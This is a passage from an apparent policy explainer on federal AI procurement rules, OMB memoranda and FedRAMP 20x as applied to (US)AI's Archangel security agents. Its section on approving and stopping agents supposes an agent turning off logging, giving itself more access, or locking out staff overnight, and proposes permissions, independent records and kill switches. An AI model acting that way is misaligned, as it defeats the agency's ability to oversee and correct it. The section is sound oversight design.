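The duties of any outside model maker would depend on where the model runs. If Archangel sends an agency's records to a model on another company's servers, that company handles government data, so (US)AI would have to pass the clause's duties on to it. If (US)AI instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the data and so wouldn't count as a subcontractor. (US)AI would still be responsible for how the model behaves, and would probably have to check its origin too.

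Whether the clause applies may also depend on which contract an agency buys through. The clause is part of GSA's purchasing rules, and the law firm PilieroMazza described the June draft as applying only to GSA contracts. An agency that bought Archangel through Carahsoft on NASA's SEWP V contract might therefore get the same software without these protections, though it could ask for similar terms in its order.

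### What the buying agency has to do

The agency's duties come from two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-22, which covers buying AI, directs agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts and to guard against dependence on one vendor, and it was the basis for GSA's first draft of the clause, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). M-25-21 covers using AI, and its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government information.

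For a high-impact use, an agency must assess the AI's likely effects, test it before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. In GSA's plan for its own AI, for example, Whitman describes a board that approves high-impact uses after the responsible team submits an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests. Approved systems then undergo continuous monitoring, human checks and annual re-registration.

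Each agency decides whether its use of a product is high-impact, and for Archangel that decision could differ between modules. Drafting a statement that an employee will edit probably isn't a high-impact use. Letting an agent change who can log in to an emergency services system is much more likely to be one. Separate rules will probably apply to the classified version the State Department ordered, because M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems.

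Neither GSA nor (US)AI can do this work for the agency. A contractor must provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model, but the agency still chooses the settings.

### Approving, recording and stopping an agent's actions

Archangel's agents may be able to change security settings themselves, so an agency needs to decide which changes require a person's approval. OMB's memorandum calls for human oversight of high-impact AI but leaves the agency to work out what that means for a particular setting. GSA's clause is more useful for finding out what an agent did and for stopping the agent.

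Asking a person to approve everything sounds safest but may not work well. If the agents proposed 150 changes a day and each took four minutes to check, the agency would need ten hours of staff time every day. Reviewers under that sort of pressure tend to approve requests without reading them. An agency could instead sort the changes by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily staff could undo it:

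| Proposed change | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Turn multi-factor login back on for one employee | The agent acts and notifies staff |
| Change the login settings of an account that runs an automated program | A named administrator approves it first |
| Block a whole office from the network | Two people approve it first |
| Turn off logging, or give the agent more access | The agent can't do it |

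These rules are only examples. The last one matters most, because the agency relies on the logs to check whether the agent followed the other three. The agency should enforce that rule through the permissions on the agent's account, since an LLM can't be relied on to follow a written instruction.

GSA's clause helps with the records by requiring a summary of an agent's steps. The summary must include an administrative audit trail, show when human reviewers had access, and be available through a documented software connection so the agency can collect it automatically. But the contractor only has to summarise what the system already records, so a product that records little would produce a thin summary. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency could learn that an agent disabled an account at 2:14 a.m. after reading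 a particular log, but not why the model judged the log suspicious.

The agency should therefore keep its own record of every setting before and after a change, on a system the agent can't alter. The agency could then check the vendor's summary and reverse a mistake without the vendor's help.

The government has a legal right to suspend the model at any time, but that right doesn't give staff a technical way to stop an agent. If an agent starts locking out staff overnight, the employee on duty needs to be able to disable its account immediately, without first finding the contracting officer. Suspension also doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made. A pilot is a good time to practice stopping the agent halfway through a task and to measure how long staff take to restore the old settings.

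### FedRAMP 20x

Neither GSA's clause nor OMB's memoranda replace the FedRAMP security review. In the traditional review, a cloud provider writes a long plan explaining how it meets each control, an independent assessor checks it, and the provider usually needs a federal agency to sponsor it. Under FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, the provider uses automated checks to show that it meets a shorter list of security goals. FedRAMP's first trials of 20x didn't require a sponsor.

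The new route should help small firms most, because a company that no agency has heard of struggles to find a sponsor. It should also keep the evidence more up to date, since a provider can repeat an automated check every day but won't rewrite a long plan that often. However, an automated check finds only the problems that someone designed it to find. GSA maintains that 20x is as rigorous as the earlier process, and the best test of that claim will be how many serious flaws turn up in services that went through 20x.

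20x is part of a wider change at GSA. David Shive, its chief information officer, said that new technology used to take two to three years to reach agencies because reviews came before rollout. *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* (Smith, 2026) reports that GSA now runs pilots first and passes the results to standards bodies. Agencies get tools sooner, but the people running the pilots have to find more of the faults.

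(US)AI has less to gain from 20x than a newcomer would, because its platform already has a FedRAMP authorisation. The faster route could also bring it more competitors. 20x could affect demand for Archangel too, since cloud providers on that route need fewer written statements but more automated evidence, and Archangel offers both.

### Is the burden worth it for a small firm?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If meeting the AI clause cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales and 0.002% for one with $10 billion. CGP (2026) warned in its comments on the March draft that unnecessary burdens could push companies out of the government market and leave agencies "less, not more, secure".

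A direct contract makes complying with the clause harder for (US)AI in one respect, because the firm has no reseller to handle the paperwork. If the firm relies on a large AI company's model, it also has to get that company to accept the government's terms, and it has little bargaining power as a small customer.

Some of the duties should be cheap. Reporting violations within 72 hours costs little unless one occurs, and a security company should already keep good logs. Building a way for agencies to test the live product, or running two versions of a model side by side for a month, could cost far more. The final clause requires only "reasonable" or "best" efforts on these costlier duties, which makes them more affordable for a small firm but gives the agency a weaker guarantee.

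The data and logging rules are probably worth the burden for a product like Archangel, because an attacker who obtained its records of an agency's weaknesses could do a lot of damage, whatever the vendor's size. The case for testing compliance software for "unsolicited ideological content" is much weaker, since a statement about password resets leaves little room for ideology. GSA could reduce the burden on small firms with little loss of security by limiting that test to products that answer the public's questions or advise on policy.
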